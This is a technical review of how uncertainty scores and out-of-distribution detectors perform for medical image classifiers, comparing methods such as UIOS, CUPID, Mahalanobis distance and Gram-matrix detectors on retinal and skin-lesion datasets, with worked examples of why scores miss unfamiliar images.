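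| Untrained conditions, same five clinics | 1,380 | 86.67% |
| Untrained conditions, JSIEC | 502 | 82.27% |
| Fundus photographs too poor to use | 1,066 | 89.40% |
| Everyday pictures (VOC 2012) | 17,125 | 96.18% |
| Scans of blood vessels in the retina | 304 | 99.01% |

The photographs in the two JSIEC rows come from one collection, which removes many of the other differences that usually accompany a new disease. UIOS flagged 82% of the photographs of untrained conditions and 23% of those of trained ones, so the score must have responded to the diseases and not only to the source of the photographs. The two rows for the five clinics show the same pattern, with 87% flagged for untrained conditions and 10% for trained ones.

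However, the test left out some of the most difficult cases. The researchers removed JSIEC's categories for hard exudates, cotton-wool spots and a few other signs, to avoid confusion between several abnormalities. Exudates and cotton-wool spots are pale patches that also occur in diabetic retinopathy, one of the diseases used in training. A network might confidently misdiagnose an eye that has such patches for another reason. Excluding these photographs was reasonable, because it is hard to say whether they show a disease used in training, but the detection rate would probably have been lower with them.

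UIOS did not flag about 184 of the five clinics' 1,380 photographs of conditions it had not been trained on, and it assigned each of them one of its nine diagnoses. It also did not flag about 650 everyday pictures, which a simple check for a round outline would probably have caught.

In the test on the same five clinics, UIOS flagged 9.75% of the photographs, and 8.06% of all the photographs were flagged even though the network had diagnosed them correctly. So about five in six alarms sent a specialist a photograph that needed no correction. The share of photographs that were correctly diagnosed but flagged rose to 15.40% on JSIEC and to 30.09% on the early and ambiguous cases. The network had been trained on the conditions in those early and ambiguous cases, but UIOS still flagged nearly half of them, so a clinic can't tell from an alarm whether an eye has an unknown disease or an unclear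 form of a known one.

Wang and colleagues' headline comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of UIOS. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive diagnoses that are right with the share of diseased cases that it finds. On the early and ambiguous cases, a standard network scored 64.74% and UIOS with its threshold scored 91.91%. But the 91.91% excludes the 47.55% of photographs that UIOS flagged. With those included, UIOS scored 77.15%.

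On most of the out-of-distribution sets, UIOS had a higher detection rate than Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble, predictions on altered copies of the image, and the entropy of a standard network. One exception was the set of JSIEC images showing conditions the networks hadn't been trained on, where the standard network's entropy did slightly better. The ensemble was weaker than usual because it combined versions of one network saved during a single training run instead of separately trained networks.

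### New hospitals and the natural-image control

In their 2026 tests of CUPID, Xu and Fan compared nine scores on the same out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets. PAPILA and ACRIMA are glaucoma datasets, like the training set GLV2, and CIFAR-10 is the natural-image control. The figures are averages over three runs. IGRUE scores an image by its reconstruction error, somewhat as an autoencoder does.

| Score | PAPILA, AUROC | ACRIMA, AUROC | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, AUPR |
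|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUPID, aleatoric | 0.379 | 0.717 | 0.983 | 0.998 |
| CUPID, epistemic | 0.877 | 0.978 | 0.898 | 0.991 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.733 | 0.869 | 0.887 | 0.986 |
| Rate-in | 0.328 | 0.363 | 0.620 | 0.927 |
| IGRUE | 0.636 | 0.941 | 0.978 | 0.998 |
| PostNet, aleatoric | 0.638 | 0.549 | 0.657 | 0.952 |
| PostNet, epistemic | 0.577 | 0.685 | 0.773 | 0.976 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.707 | 0.708 | 0.643 | 0.959 |
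| Evidential network | 0.515 | 0.680 | 0.660 | 0.963 |
| Chance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.93 |

CUPID's aleatoric score is the best of the nine on CIFAR-10 and the second worst on PAPILA. Its AUROC on PAPILA is 0.379, so a random PAPILA photograph gets a higher uncertainty score than a random GLV2 photograph only about 38% of the time. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC on PAPILA to 0.621 but reduce it on CIFAR-10 to 0.017.

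The epistemic score did well on all three datasets. Monte Carlo dropout had the second-best result on PAPILA, although Xu and Fan describe it as underperforming in out-of-distribution detection. Rate-in, another form of dropout, had the lowest AUROC on every dataset, and its AUPR of 0.927 on CIFAR-10 was no better than chance.

The CIFAR-10 control was a poor guide to which score would work on PAPILA. The rank correlation between the scores' AUROCs on CIFAR-10 and PAPILA is only 0.15, where 1 means that the two rankings agree completely and about 0 means that they are unrelated. The control was much more informative for ACRIMA, where the correlation is 0.78. Nine scores are too few for precise conclusions, but the difference makes sense, because PAPILA's photographs show the whole fundus, as GLV2's do, while ACRIMA's show only the area around the optic disc and so look obviously different.

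The way CUPID's aleatoric module was trained may explain why its score behaved so differently on PAPILA and CIFAR-10. The module was trained to predict the size of the network's error, using only familiar photographs. PAPILA's photographs may produce features within the training range, in which case the score would reflect how clear-cut each case looks. PAPILA excludes patients without a usable photograph, so many of its cases may look quite clear. A CIFAR-10 picture of a truck probably produces features far outside the training range. Xu and Fan suggest that the score rises where features are both rare and unpredictable, but the module was trained on no such features, so nothing ensured that it would give them a high score.

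The epistemic score depends on whether the diagnosis changes when the module alters the feature. The score was more useful on PAPILA, but it's not clear which difference it detected. According to Xu and Fan, PAPILA's photographs are darker, redder and lower in contrast than GLV2's, and resizing distorts their shape. If the distortion caused part of the result, AUROC would be lower at a hospital that resized its photographs without distorting them.

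### Finding errors and finding unfamiliar images

Xu and Fan also tested how well the scores find the network's wrong answers on familiar images, a task called misclassification detection. They used GLV2 and the skin-lesion collection HAM10000. Here the AUROC measures how well a score ranks wrong answers above right ones.

| Score | Errors on GLV2, AUROC | Errors on HAM10000, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
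| CUPID, aleatoric | 0.870 | 0.769 |
| CUPID, epistemic | 0.769 | 0.855 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.768 | 0.829 |
| Rate-in | 0.815 | 0.846 |
| IGRUE | 0.642 | 0.548 |
| PostNet, aleatoric | 0.671 | 0.793 |
| PostNet, epistemic | 0.559 | 0.751 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.829 | 0.793 |
| Evidential network | 0.503 | 0.837 |

Rate-in and IGRUE contrast most clearly. Rate-in was the second-best score for finding errors on skin lesions and the third-best on fundus photographs, but the worst for finding unfamiliar images. IGRUE was among the best at detecting ACRIMA and CIFAR-10, but its AUROC for errors on HAM10000 was close to chance. Both scores used the same diagnostic network, so the difference can't come from one network having made mistakes that were easier to detect. A hospital that chose a score because it caught misdiagnoses among its own patients could find that it fails to flag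 photographs from elsewhere.

The comparison is less fair for the other methods because each had to find the errors of its own network. PostNet's network classified only 71.8% of GLV2's test photographs correctly, compared with 90.9% for the network CUPID used.

CUPID's aleatoric score was better at finding errors on GLV2, and its epistemic score was better on HAM10000. Xu and Fan conclude that noise causes most of the uncertainty on GLV2 and that a lack of knowledge matters more on HAM10000. They note that GLV2's images are noisier by their measure and that HAM10000's seven classes are very unequal in size, some with few examples. The explanation is plausible, but PostNet's results don't support it, because its aleatoric score beat its epistemic score on both datasets.

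CUPID's position in the network also affects how well its scores perform. When Xu and Fan moved it earlier, the epistemic score's AUROC for errors rose from 0.855 to 0.901 on HAM10000 but only from 0.769 to 0.789 on GLV2. The aleatoric score got worse on both datasets.

### How firm are the CUPID results?

Three runs are enough to show that the aleatoric score fails on PAPILA, since its standard deviation there was only 0.027. Smaller differences are less certain. On CIFAR-10, the epistemic score had an AUROC of 0.898 with a standard deviation of 0.054, so its lead over Monte Carlo dropout (0.887) could easily be due to chance.

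The epistemic score also depends on λ₁, the setting that controls how strongly training rewards a large change in the feature.

| λ₁ | PAPILA, AUROC | ACRIMA, AUROC | CIFAR-10, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.836 | 0.975 | 0.896 |
| 0.01 (used in the main tests) | 0.877 | 0.978 | 0.898 |
| 0.02 | 0.802 | 0.904 | 0.528 |

With λ₁ at 0.02, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 averaged 0.528 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.293. At least one run must therefore have had an AUROC of about 0.36 or lower. Doubling λ₁ was enough to make the score fail the control in some runs.

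Xu and Fan write that they chose 0.01 because it best balanced stability and accuracy in OOD detection. Their supporting results come from the same three OOD datasets as the main comparison, so they tuned the setting on the test data. The benefit was probably modest, because on PAPILA the epistemic score beats Monte Carlo dropout at all three values. But a clinic wouldn't have PAPILA's photographs in advance, and could have chosen 0.02.

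Another experiment raises doubts about why the score works. The reward for changing the feature is central to CUPID's rationale, but when Xu and Fan removed it, the AUROC on PAPILA fell only from 0.877 to 0.839, hardly more than the variation between runs. The AUROC on ACRIMA barely changed. Training the epistemic part without the aleatoric part lowered the AUROC on PAPILA more, to 0.771.

The choice of competing methods also limits the comparison. Xu and Fan ran all the other methods themselves, and their version of Monte Carlo dropout has only one dropout layer, so its predictions can vary little between passes. The comparison leaves out the highest softmax probability, which is the simplest score available, and two of the most common alternatives, a deep ensemble and the Mahalanobis distance. It therefore can't show whether CUPID is better than any of these three.

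Every network in the OOD tests was trained only on GLV2, and both unfamiliar fundus collections, PAPILA and ACRIMA, cover the same disease, glaucoma. The results therefore don't show how CUPID would respond to an eye disease missing from its training data, a case Wang and colleagues did test with UIOS. Xu and Fan also don't report how accurately the network diagnosed glaucoma on PAPILA and ACRIMA. If it was as accurate there as on GLV2, the low aleatoric scores on PAPILA would have been justified.

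## Do uncertainty scores flag unfamiliar skin images?

Xu and Fan used the HAM10000 skin images only to test whether uncertainty scores flag misdiagnoses, so the evidence on unfamiliar skin images comes from other studies. Detectors generally catch most everyday pictures and tissue slides, but they do worse on healthy skin and much worse on diseases absent from training. In the newest test, from October 2026, two of the most common scores did no better than chance on unseen diagnoses.

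### Everyday pictures

*Uncertainty-aware skin cancer detection* (Tabarisaadi, Khosravi and Nahavandi, 2022) used three methods to train networks to recognise skin cancer: Monte Carlo dropout, Bayesian ensembling (a relative of the deep ensemble) and a spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, which builds distance from the training data into the network's output. It then ran the trained networks on pictures from CIFAR-10.

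Its final layer is a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows as an image's feature moves away from the training features. This helps only if unfamiliar pictures produce unusual features, and an ordinary network may give a truck and a mole much the same feature. Spectral normalisation is meant to prevent that by limiting how much each layer can stretch its input. Many networks consist of layers that add a correction f(x) to their input, so that h(x) = x + f(x). If f can stretch distances by a factor of at most α, and α is below 1, then for any two inputs

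(1 − α) ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α) ‖x − x′‖.

With α = 0.5, two images that start 10 units apart are between 5 and 15 units apart after one layer. After ten such layers, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 0.01. The guarantee is also based on distances between pixels, which have little to do with medicine. A photograph of the same mole under a different lamp could be further from the original than a photograph of an unseen disease.

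Tabarisaadi and colleagues compared the methods by "uncertainty accuracy", which is usually the share of images on which the network is either right and certain or wrong and uncertain, with a threshold separating certain from uncertain. Any diagnosis of a CIFAR-10 picture, such as a truck, is wrong, so on CIFAR-10 the measure is the share of pictures flagged as uncertain. A detector that flagged every image would score 100%, so the figure means little without the uncertainty accuracy on skin images, which the study also reports.

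Pacheco, Sastry and colleagues (2020), in *On Out-of-Distribution Detection Algorithms With Deep Neural Skin Cancer Classifiers*, used a wider range of unfamiliar images. They trained four networks (DenseNet-121, MobileNet-v2, ResNet-50 and VGGNet-16) on the ISIC 2019 images and tested them on six OOD sets, one of them from ImageNet. The network designs date from 2014 to 2018, and newer ones have since superseded them.

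Besides the Mahalanobis distance, they tested a method based on Gram matrices. Each layer of an image network produces many maps, and each map shows where one pattern occurs in the image. If the rows of F are these maps, the Gram matrix

G = F Fᵀ

records how strongly each pair of patterns occurs in the same places. For every diagnosis, the method stores the smallest value λ and the largest value Λ that each entry of G takes over the training images. If an entry of a new image has the value g, its deviation is

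- 0 if g lies between λ and Λ
- (λ − g) / |λ| if g is below λ
- (g − Λ) / |Λ| if g is above Λ.

Suppose the training images of melanoma gave values from 20 to 50. A new image with a value of 60 has a deviation of 10/50 = 0.2, and one with a value of 15 has 5/20 = 0.25. The method divides each layer's deviation by that layer's average deviation on held-out familiar images, then adds up the results over all layers.

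Pacheco and colleagues adapted the method by rescaling the values in every layer to the same range, so that no layer dominates the sum. Neither version needs OOD images, but their Mahalanobis detector does, because it has to learn how to weight the distances it combines from several layers.

### Tissue slides and healthy skin

The threshold in these tests accepts 95% of the familiar images, so the false-positive rate is 5%. The table gives the share of each OOD set that the detectors flagged, averaged over the four networks.

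| OOD images | Mahalanobis | Gram | Adapted Gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides of bowel cancer | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| Everyday pictures (ImageNet) | 87% | 82% | 87% |
| Skin images with a large black box | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Skin images with a smaller black box | 91% | 87% | 95% |
| Ordinary photographs of healthy skin | 70% | 82% | 83% |
| Dermoscopic images of healthy skin | 37% | 75% | 75% |

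The hardest set consists of patches of lesion-free skin cropped from ISIC 2019 images. They come from the same cameras and clinics as the training images and differ mainly in having no lesion. A clinic could easily take such a picture by pointing the dermatoscope slightly to one side. The best detectors still missed a quarter of these patches, and the network would have given each missed patch a diagnosis.

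This difference didn't show up on the everyday pictures from ImageNet. The Mahalanobis distance and the adapted Gram method flagged the same share of them on average, but the adapted Gram method flagged twice as many dermoscopic images of healthy skin. All three detectors flagged a larger share of the tissue slides than of the everyday pictures, so the everyday pictures weren't the easiest set to detect.

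Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2023) reused three of these collections, which contain 1,350 tissue slides, 723 ordinary photographs of healthy skin and 1,565 dermoscopic patches. They added retinal photographs from the Kaggle collection and withheld some diagnoses from training. They could therefore test the same skin network on both unfamiliar types of imaging (a change of modality) and unfamiliar diagnoses (a change of class). Results for the two should be reported separately, because a detector can reject every tissue slide and still miss most unseen skin diseases.

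### The "unknown" images of the 2019 competition

Pacheco and colleagues also ran their detectors on the unseen skin diseases in the ISIC 2019 competition's "unknown" class, which the competition's algorithms had labelled correctly only 6% of the time. The Mahalanobis distance had flagged nearly nine in ten tissue slides, but on these images it was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.56 across the four networks. The Gram method reached 0.67 to 0.70, and the adapted version 0.69 to 0.70.

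The average precision, the AUPR calculated from a ranked list, was 20% to 22% for the Mahalanobis distance. This is probably near chance, since that score's AUROC is close to 0.5. The Gram methods reached 29% to 34%. They detected some of the unknown lesions, but a dermatologist working down the list from the top would also have seen many familiar ones.

Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) report in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* that Gessert and colleagues added a mechanism for an unknown category to their ensemble. The ensemble's balanced accuracy fell from 74.2% in cross-validation to 63.4% on the official test. A system that averaged 74.2% over the eight known classes and got every unknown image wrong would average 66.0% over all nine, so the unknown class could account for much of the fall, but probably not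 all of it.

Combalia, Hueto and colleagues (2020) are more optimistic in *Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks for Dermoscopic Image Classification*. They computed uncertainty from repeated random predictions on the ISIC 2018 and 2019 data and conclude that it can detect difficult and OOD images. However, detecting difficult images and detecting OOD images are separate tasks, and the fundus tests showed that a score can be good at one and poor at the other.

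The source of the images also matters. Torop treated six of the ISIC 2019 classes as familiar and two as unseen, and tested two detectors that needed no examples of unseen classes. Most of the images come from two collections, HAM10000 and BCN, which is from Barcelona.

| Images tested | Detector A, AUROC | Detector B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All of ISIC 2019 | 0.694 | 0.642 |
| HAM10000 only | 0.758 | 0.765 |
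| BCN only | 0.645 | 0.504 |

Detector B was slightly better than detector A on HAM10000 but no better than chance on BCN. Shakir and colleagues describe BCN's images as less standardised and closer to real conditions. Unseen classes could be harder to pick out when the familiar images already vary a lot, although the two collections may also contain different examples of the unseen diseases. Either way, a result on HAM10000 alone could make a detector look better than it would be in an ordinary clinic.

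### Rare conditions and training with outliers

Dermoscopic collections cover only a few diagnoses, nearly all of them pigmented lesions. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) covers a much wider range, including acne and eczema. Its data include 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. Medical assistants took up to six photographs per case with ordinary digital cameras.

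They called a condition common if the data included at least 100 cases of it. That gave 26 common conditions and 199 rare ones, which they divided so that no rare condition appeared in more than one group.

| | Common conditions | Cases | Rare conditions | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 26 | 8,854 | 68 | 1,111 |
| Validation | 26 | 1,251 | 66 | 1,082 |
| Test | 26 | 1,192 | 65 | 937 |

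The network could therefore train on some rare conditions, but in the test it had to detect different ones. Nobody can collect examples of everything for an "other" class, and this setup partly addresses that problem. The network has to learn something that rare conditions have in common, or at least something that sets them apart from the 26 common ones.

Guha Roy and colleagues gave every rare condition in the training set its own class. Some of these classes had only one or two cases. The uncertainty score is the total probability of all the rare classes:

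u(x) = Σ_c p(c | x), summed over the rare training conditions c.

Training minimises a loss with two parts. If y is the correct class of a training case and "group" is its correct group, common or rare, the loss is

L = −log p(y | x) − λ log p(group | x).

Suppose a network gives three common classes probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and two rare classes probabilities of 0.25 and 0.15. The uncertainty score is 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40. If the case belongs to the first rare class, the first part of the loss is −ln 0.25 = 1.39 and the second is −ln 0.40 = 0.92. With λ = 0.1, the total loss is 1.39 + 0.1 × 0.92 = 1.48.

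The first part rewards the network for naming the right condition. The second rewards it for putting probability on any rare condition, even the wrong one, which is what the test requires. An unseen rash won't match any of the 68 rare training classes, but if the network gives each a probability of 0.01, they add up to a score of 0.68.

The table compares this method with simpler ones. All but the last row are averages over five training runs.

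| Method | Trains on rare cases? | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy on common conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | No | 0.721 | 81.3% | 69.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.681 | 90.4% | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 0.729 | 81.0% | 68.2% |
| One "other" class | Yes | 0.756 | 72.3% | 72.8% |
| One class per rare condition, λ = 0 | Yes | 0.783 | 72.9% | 75.6% |
| One class per rare condition, λ = 0.1 | Yes | 0.794 | 65.9% | 74.0% |
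| Ensemble of five varied networks | Yes | 0.830 | 61.4% | 76.3% |

Outlier exposure hardly helped. It trains the network to spread its probability evenly for rare cases, but still scores images by their highest probability. Most of the improvement came from giving the rare cases their own classes, first one shared class and then 68 separate ones. The second part of the loss lowered the FPR95 by 7 points but raised the AUROC by only about 0.01, roughly the variation between runs.

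With λ = 1, the AUROC fell to 0.713, lower than with no rare cases, and accuracy on the common conditions fell to 50.5%. Guha Roy and colleagues appear to have chosen λ = 0.1 after comparing results on the test set, so the figure of 0.794 may be slightly too high.

They attribute the Mahalanobis distance's poor result to small classes. The method estimates how 512 features vary together within each class, and some of the 26 conditions have too few cases for a reliable estimate. They note that popular benchmarks usually have classes of equal size, so they would not expose this weakness.

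The number of rare training conditions made a large difference as well.

| Rare conditions in training | Cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.721 |
| 17 | 230 | 0.731 |
| 34 | 483 | 0.774 |
| 51 | 768 | 0.787 |
| 68 | 1,111 | 0.794 |

A hospital with a couple of hundred rare cases would have gained almost nothing from training on them. The AUROC was still rising at 68 conditions, so adding more conditions might help. But all the rare cases came from the same sites as the common ones. The experiment doesn't show whether a network trained on rare rashes would also flag a tissue slide or a photograph from an unfamiliar clinic.

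The best result came from an ensemble of five networks, three first trained on a huge collection of everyday photographs and two trained partly on unlabelled skin photographs. Even this ensemble had an FPR95 of 61.4%, meaning that a threshold that classifies 95% of one group correctly misclassifies 61% of the other. These networks are also out of date, and 0.83 is best read as what one large research team achieved in 2021.

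### Why lower confidence than on moles is not enough

Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, trained ensembles of five networks to tell melanomas from moles. They used SE-ResNet-50, another network design that newer ones have superseded. They tested their main model on 132 actinic keratoses (scaly patches that can turn into cancer) and 1,518 seborrheic keratoses (harmless growths). All the images in this comparison came from the ISIC archive, so they differed mainly in diagnosis.

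The model was less confident on both kinds of keratosis than on moles, as one would hope, but about as confident on them as on melanomas. For the keratoses, the comparison used the model's confidence in a melanoma prediction, so the model in effect treated the unseen lesions much like real melanomas.

Young and colleagues compared the groups with the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which gave P-values of 0.754 for actinic keratosis and 0.480 for seborrheic keratosis. Like the AUROC, the test compares every image in one group with every image in the other. P-values this high mean that the AUROCs for keratoses against melanomas were too close to 0.5 to distinguish from chance. They don't prove that keratoses and melanomas scored the same, and with only 132 actinic keratoses, the test could have missed a modest difference. The seborrheic keratosis comparison used far more unfamiliar images.

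An invented example shows why this defeats a threshold. Suppose the familiar images are 900 moles and 100 melanomas. A random keratosis has a higher uncertainty score than a random mole 80% of the time, but beats a random melanoma only 50% of the time. The overall AUROC is

0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.77,

which looks respectable because most of the familiar images are moles. Now suppose the clinic lowers the threshold until it flags 70% of the keratoses. If keratoses and melanomas have the same spread of scores, it flags 70% of the melanomas too. The network then decides few of the cases it was built for, and the alarm doesn't tell the dermatologist which lesions are of an unknown kind. Raising the threshold to keep the melanomas lets the keratoses through with them, and each one gets the label "melanoma" or "mole".

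A clinic may not mind, because it would want a dermatologist to examine a suspected melanoma anyway. The score is then useful as a warning that a lesion is not an obvious mole, even though it doesn't work as a detector of diseases absent from the training data.

Young and colleagues also trained models with a "gambler's loss", which lets the network abstain from classifying an image. These models abstained no more often on keratoses than on melanomas. Training them to abstain on difficult familiar lesions evidently did not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

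### Other cameras and smartphones

Models often remain too confident on unfamiliar photographs. On photographs of 101 lesions that clinics had sent to dermatologists for remote diagnosis, Young and colleagues' main model was right 77.2% of the time, although its confidence implied 90.7%. Of the 79 lesions in that collection with more than one photograph from the same visit, 24 got a different answer depending on which photograph the model received.

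Shakir and colleagues' 2026 audit is the most recent test of unseen diagnoses and a change of device. They trained networks on 11,259 images, 9,431 from HAM10000 and 1,828 from the Derm7pt collection, to distinguish basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer), melanoma, moles and benign keratosis. The image-reading part of each network was EfficientNetV2-S, a 2021 design, so even this study doesn't test the newest models.

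For unseen diagnoses, they used 362 photographs from Stanford's Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) that show conditions outside the four classes. The familiar images were a held-out tenth of the training sources, or about 1,126 images. One of their scores was the energy,

E(x) = −τ log Σ_k exp(z_k / τ),

where z_k are the logits and τ is a constant. Unlike softmax, the energy keeps the overall level of the logits. In the five-grade retinopathy example, with logits of 2, 0.5, 0, −1 and −1 and τ = 1, the energy is −2.4, and subtracting 10 from every logit raises it to 7.6. An image that produces only weak responses can therefore get a high energy even if its top probability is high.

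| Score | AUROC | AUPR | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − highest probability | 0.502 | 0.251 | 97.2% |
| Entropy | 0.515 | 0.283 | 96.9% |
| Energy | 0.599 | 0.385 | 96.9% |
| Chance | 0.5 | about 0.24 | 95% |

With groups of this size, sampling error moves an AUROC by about 0.02, so neither the highest probability nor the entropy was distinguishable from chance. The energy score was better than chance overall, but at the threshold that catches 95% of the unseen diagnoses, all three scores produced slightly more false alarms than random numbers would.

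These results are worse than they look, because the DDI photographs differ from the training images in more than diagnosis. They come from another hospital and are clinical photographs, whereas most of the training images are dermoscopic. Any of these differences could have raised the scores. However, the network was trained on some clinical photographs, because Derm7pt pairs them with dermoscopic images, and this may have made DDI's photographs less unusual. The test used only one of the five networks that Shakir and colleagues trained, and another might have done somewhat better or worse.

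To test a change of device, they used 1,376 smartphone photographs from PAD-UFES-20, a Brazilian collection, all showing one of the four familiar diagnoses. Average accuracy across the five networks fell from 82.3% on familiar images to 66.0% on these photographs, so flagging many of them would have been justified.

They don't report an AUROC for separating smartphone photographs from familiar images. Instead, they combine the highest probability, entropy, energy and a measure of how many diagnoses remain plausible into one score, and give the share of images that score above various thresholds.

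| Familiar images flagged | Smartphone photographs flagged |
|---|---|
| 10.7% | 27.8% |
| 20.6% | 41.4% |
| 39.1% | 65.7% |
| 67.6% | 88.5% |

Each row is a point on the ROC curve. Joining these and the other published points with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.68. This is only an estimate from averages over five networks, but it suggests that the combined score detected the smartphone photographs better than any single score detected DDI's unseen diagnoses.

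The phone may not be the main reason uncertainty scores rise on the smartphone photographs. Moles make up 70% of the training images but only 18% of the smartphone photographs, 61% of which show basal cell carcinoma. If these networks are more confident on moles than on cancers, as Young and colleagues' model was, the scores would rise even if the camera had stayed the same. Lighting, distance and background also changed. Shakir and colleagues call the change a compound shift and decline to attribute it to the device.

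To check how much of the drop in diagnostic performance came from the mix of diagnoses, the researchers repeatedly drew 52 images of each diagnosis from both sources and compared the F1 score, averaged over the four diagnoses. The gap between familiar and smartphone images shrank from 19.4 to 14.8 points, so most of it remained. They report no such check for the uncertainty score.

The scores were also less useful for finding mistakes on smartphone photographs. With the highest probability as the score, the AUROC for separating wrong diagnoses from right ones fell from 0.818 on familiar images to 0.695 on smartphone photographs. At the combined score's strictest setting in the table, the networks were right on 97.9% of the familiar images that passed and 93.0% of the smartphone photographs that passed.

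## Why do the scores miss some unfamiliar images?

A classifier is uncertain about images near the boundary between its classes. An unfamiliar image can lie far from that boundary, and an uncertainty score based on the classifier's output will then be low, however strange the image is.

Suppose a network represents each fundus photograph as two numbers, one that rises with the amount of bleeding and one that rises with the size of the optic cup. In the training set, healthy eyes cluster around (−2, 0) and eyes with retinopathy around (2, 0). Cup size hardly varies in these images, so the network's diagnosis depends only on the first number. The "diseased" logit minus the "healthy" logit is twice that number, and the boundary between the two diagnoses is the vertical line where it is 0.

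| Photograph | Position | Distance from nearest cluster centre | Gap between logits | Highest probability | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, clearly diseased | (2, 0) | 0 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| Familiar, borderline | (0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unfamiliar | (0, 10) | 10.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unfamiliar | (2, 10) | 10 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| Unfamiliar | (5, 10) | 10.4 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

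The three unfamiliar photographs are about equally far from the training data. Only the one on the boundary gets a high uncertainty score, and an ordinary borderline eye gets the same score. The photograph at (5, 10) gets a lower score than a typical diseased eye from the training hospitals.

An ensemble can help if its members have boundaries at different angles. Suppose one member adds half the second number to the gap and another subtracts it. At (2, 10), their gaps are 9 and −1, which give probabilities of disease of 0.9999 and 0.27, and this disagreement would flag the photograph. At (5, 10), the gaps are 15 and 5, so both members give a probability above 0.99 and the ensemble misses the photograph too.

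### Confidence that grows with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the structure of a large family of networks produces very high confidence far from the training data. These networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on their input if it is positive and output 0 otherwise. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

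Now multiply an input x by a growing factor α, which moves it outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't return to one it has left, and it must eventually stay in a single region. From then on, the gap between the logits of classes k and l is

α (v_k − v_l) · x + (a_k − a_l),

where v_k holds the slopes for class k in that region and a_k is its constant. The first term grows with α and the second doesn't. Ignoring the constants, a gap of 2 becomes 10 at five times the distance, and with two classes the highest probability rises from 0.88 to 0.99995. As α increases further, the highest probability approaches 1 in almost every direction, unless two classes have identical slopes. Dividing the logits by a temperature, as ODIN does, only means that α has to be larger.

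Some classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, instead give the classes nearly equal probabilities when an image is far from all the training images. In these networks, each training image contributes to the logits in proportion to exp(−γd²), where d is its distance from the new image. With γ = 1, this factor falls from 0.37 at a distance of 1 to 0.0001 at a distance of 3, so an image far from all the training images has logits close to 0.

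The proof is of limited use for photographs because pixel values have a maximum. If they run from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.5 can only double, so a valid image can't be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until their networks classified it with 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits to 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Most of the scaled images had impossible pixel values. When the researchers cut those values back to the valid range, the networks still classified 98.7% to 99.9% of the images, depending on the network, with more than 95% confidence.

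These images are unusual, however. For the CIFAR-10 network, the median factor was 8.1, which pushes about 88% of the values in uniform noise to the maximum and makes the image nearly white. The experiment shows that valid images that produce unjustified confidence are easy to construct, but it provides little evidence of how often a clinic would receive one. The proof doesn't cover many newer designs, such as vision transformers, because they use smooth units and rescale their features inside the network.

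Hein and colleagues also tried to fix this by training networks to spread their probability evenly across classes on noise, and on the altered versions of that noise that most raised the network's confidence. For a CIFAR-10 network, this raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.850 to 0.981, with no loss of accuracy on familiar pictures. On CIFAR-100, whose pictures look much more like the training images, the AUROC went from 0.856 to 0.852. Lowering confidence far from the training data did not help detect unfamiliar images close to it, which matter most in a clinic.

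### When familiar images are ambiguous

A score can also fail because familiar images already have high scores. For example, a mildly diseased eye can be hard to tell from a healthy one in early retinopathy, when the only difference may be a few tiny red spots. Leibig and colleagues suspected this was why their networks gave many ordinary fundus photographs scores as high as those of everyday pictures.

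Suppose a clinic's 1,000 familiar photographs include 200 early cases that score between 0.35 and 0.5, and that photographs of an unseen disease score about 0.3. Any threshold low enough to flag the unseen disease also flags all 200 early cases. At a clinic where every familiar case was clear-cut, the network would give the same photographs of the unseen disease the same scores, but they would stand out because the familiar photographs would score lower.

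Li and colleagues measured this effect on ImageNet, where many photographs show objects from several classes and so have more than one defensible label. Scores based on the logits separated those photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of pictures from outside ImageNet's classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The researchers deliberately chose the ambiguous photographs, so the figure applies to the hardest part of the familiar data and not all of it. How much the problem lowers an overall AUROC depends on how common such images are, and they may be common in screening for early disease.

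Mutual information leaves out this kind of ambiguity, so it should reduce the problem. But it does not help with a photograph like the one at (5, 10), because all members of the ensemble agree on it.

### Do the scores answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues attribute these failures to the whole approach of detecting unfamiliar images with a classifier trained only on familiar data. They argue that a detector should determine whether an image comes from a different source, which neither logits nor feature distances measure. They conclude that the approach is fundamentally flawed and that no adjustment to the score will fix it.

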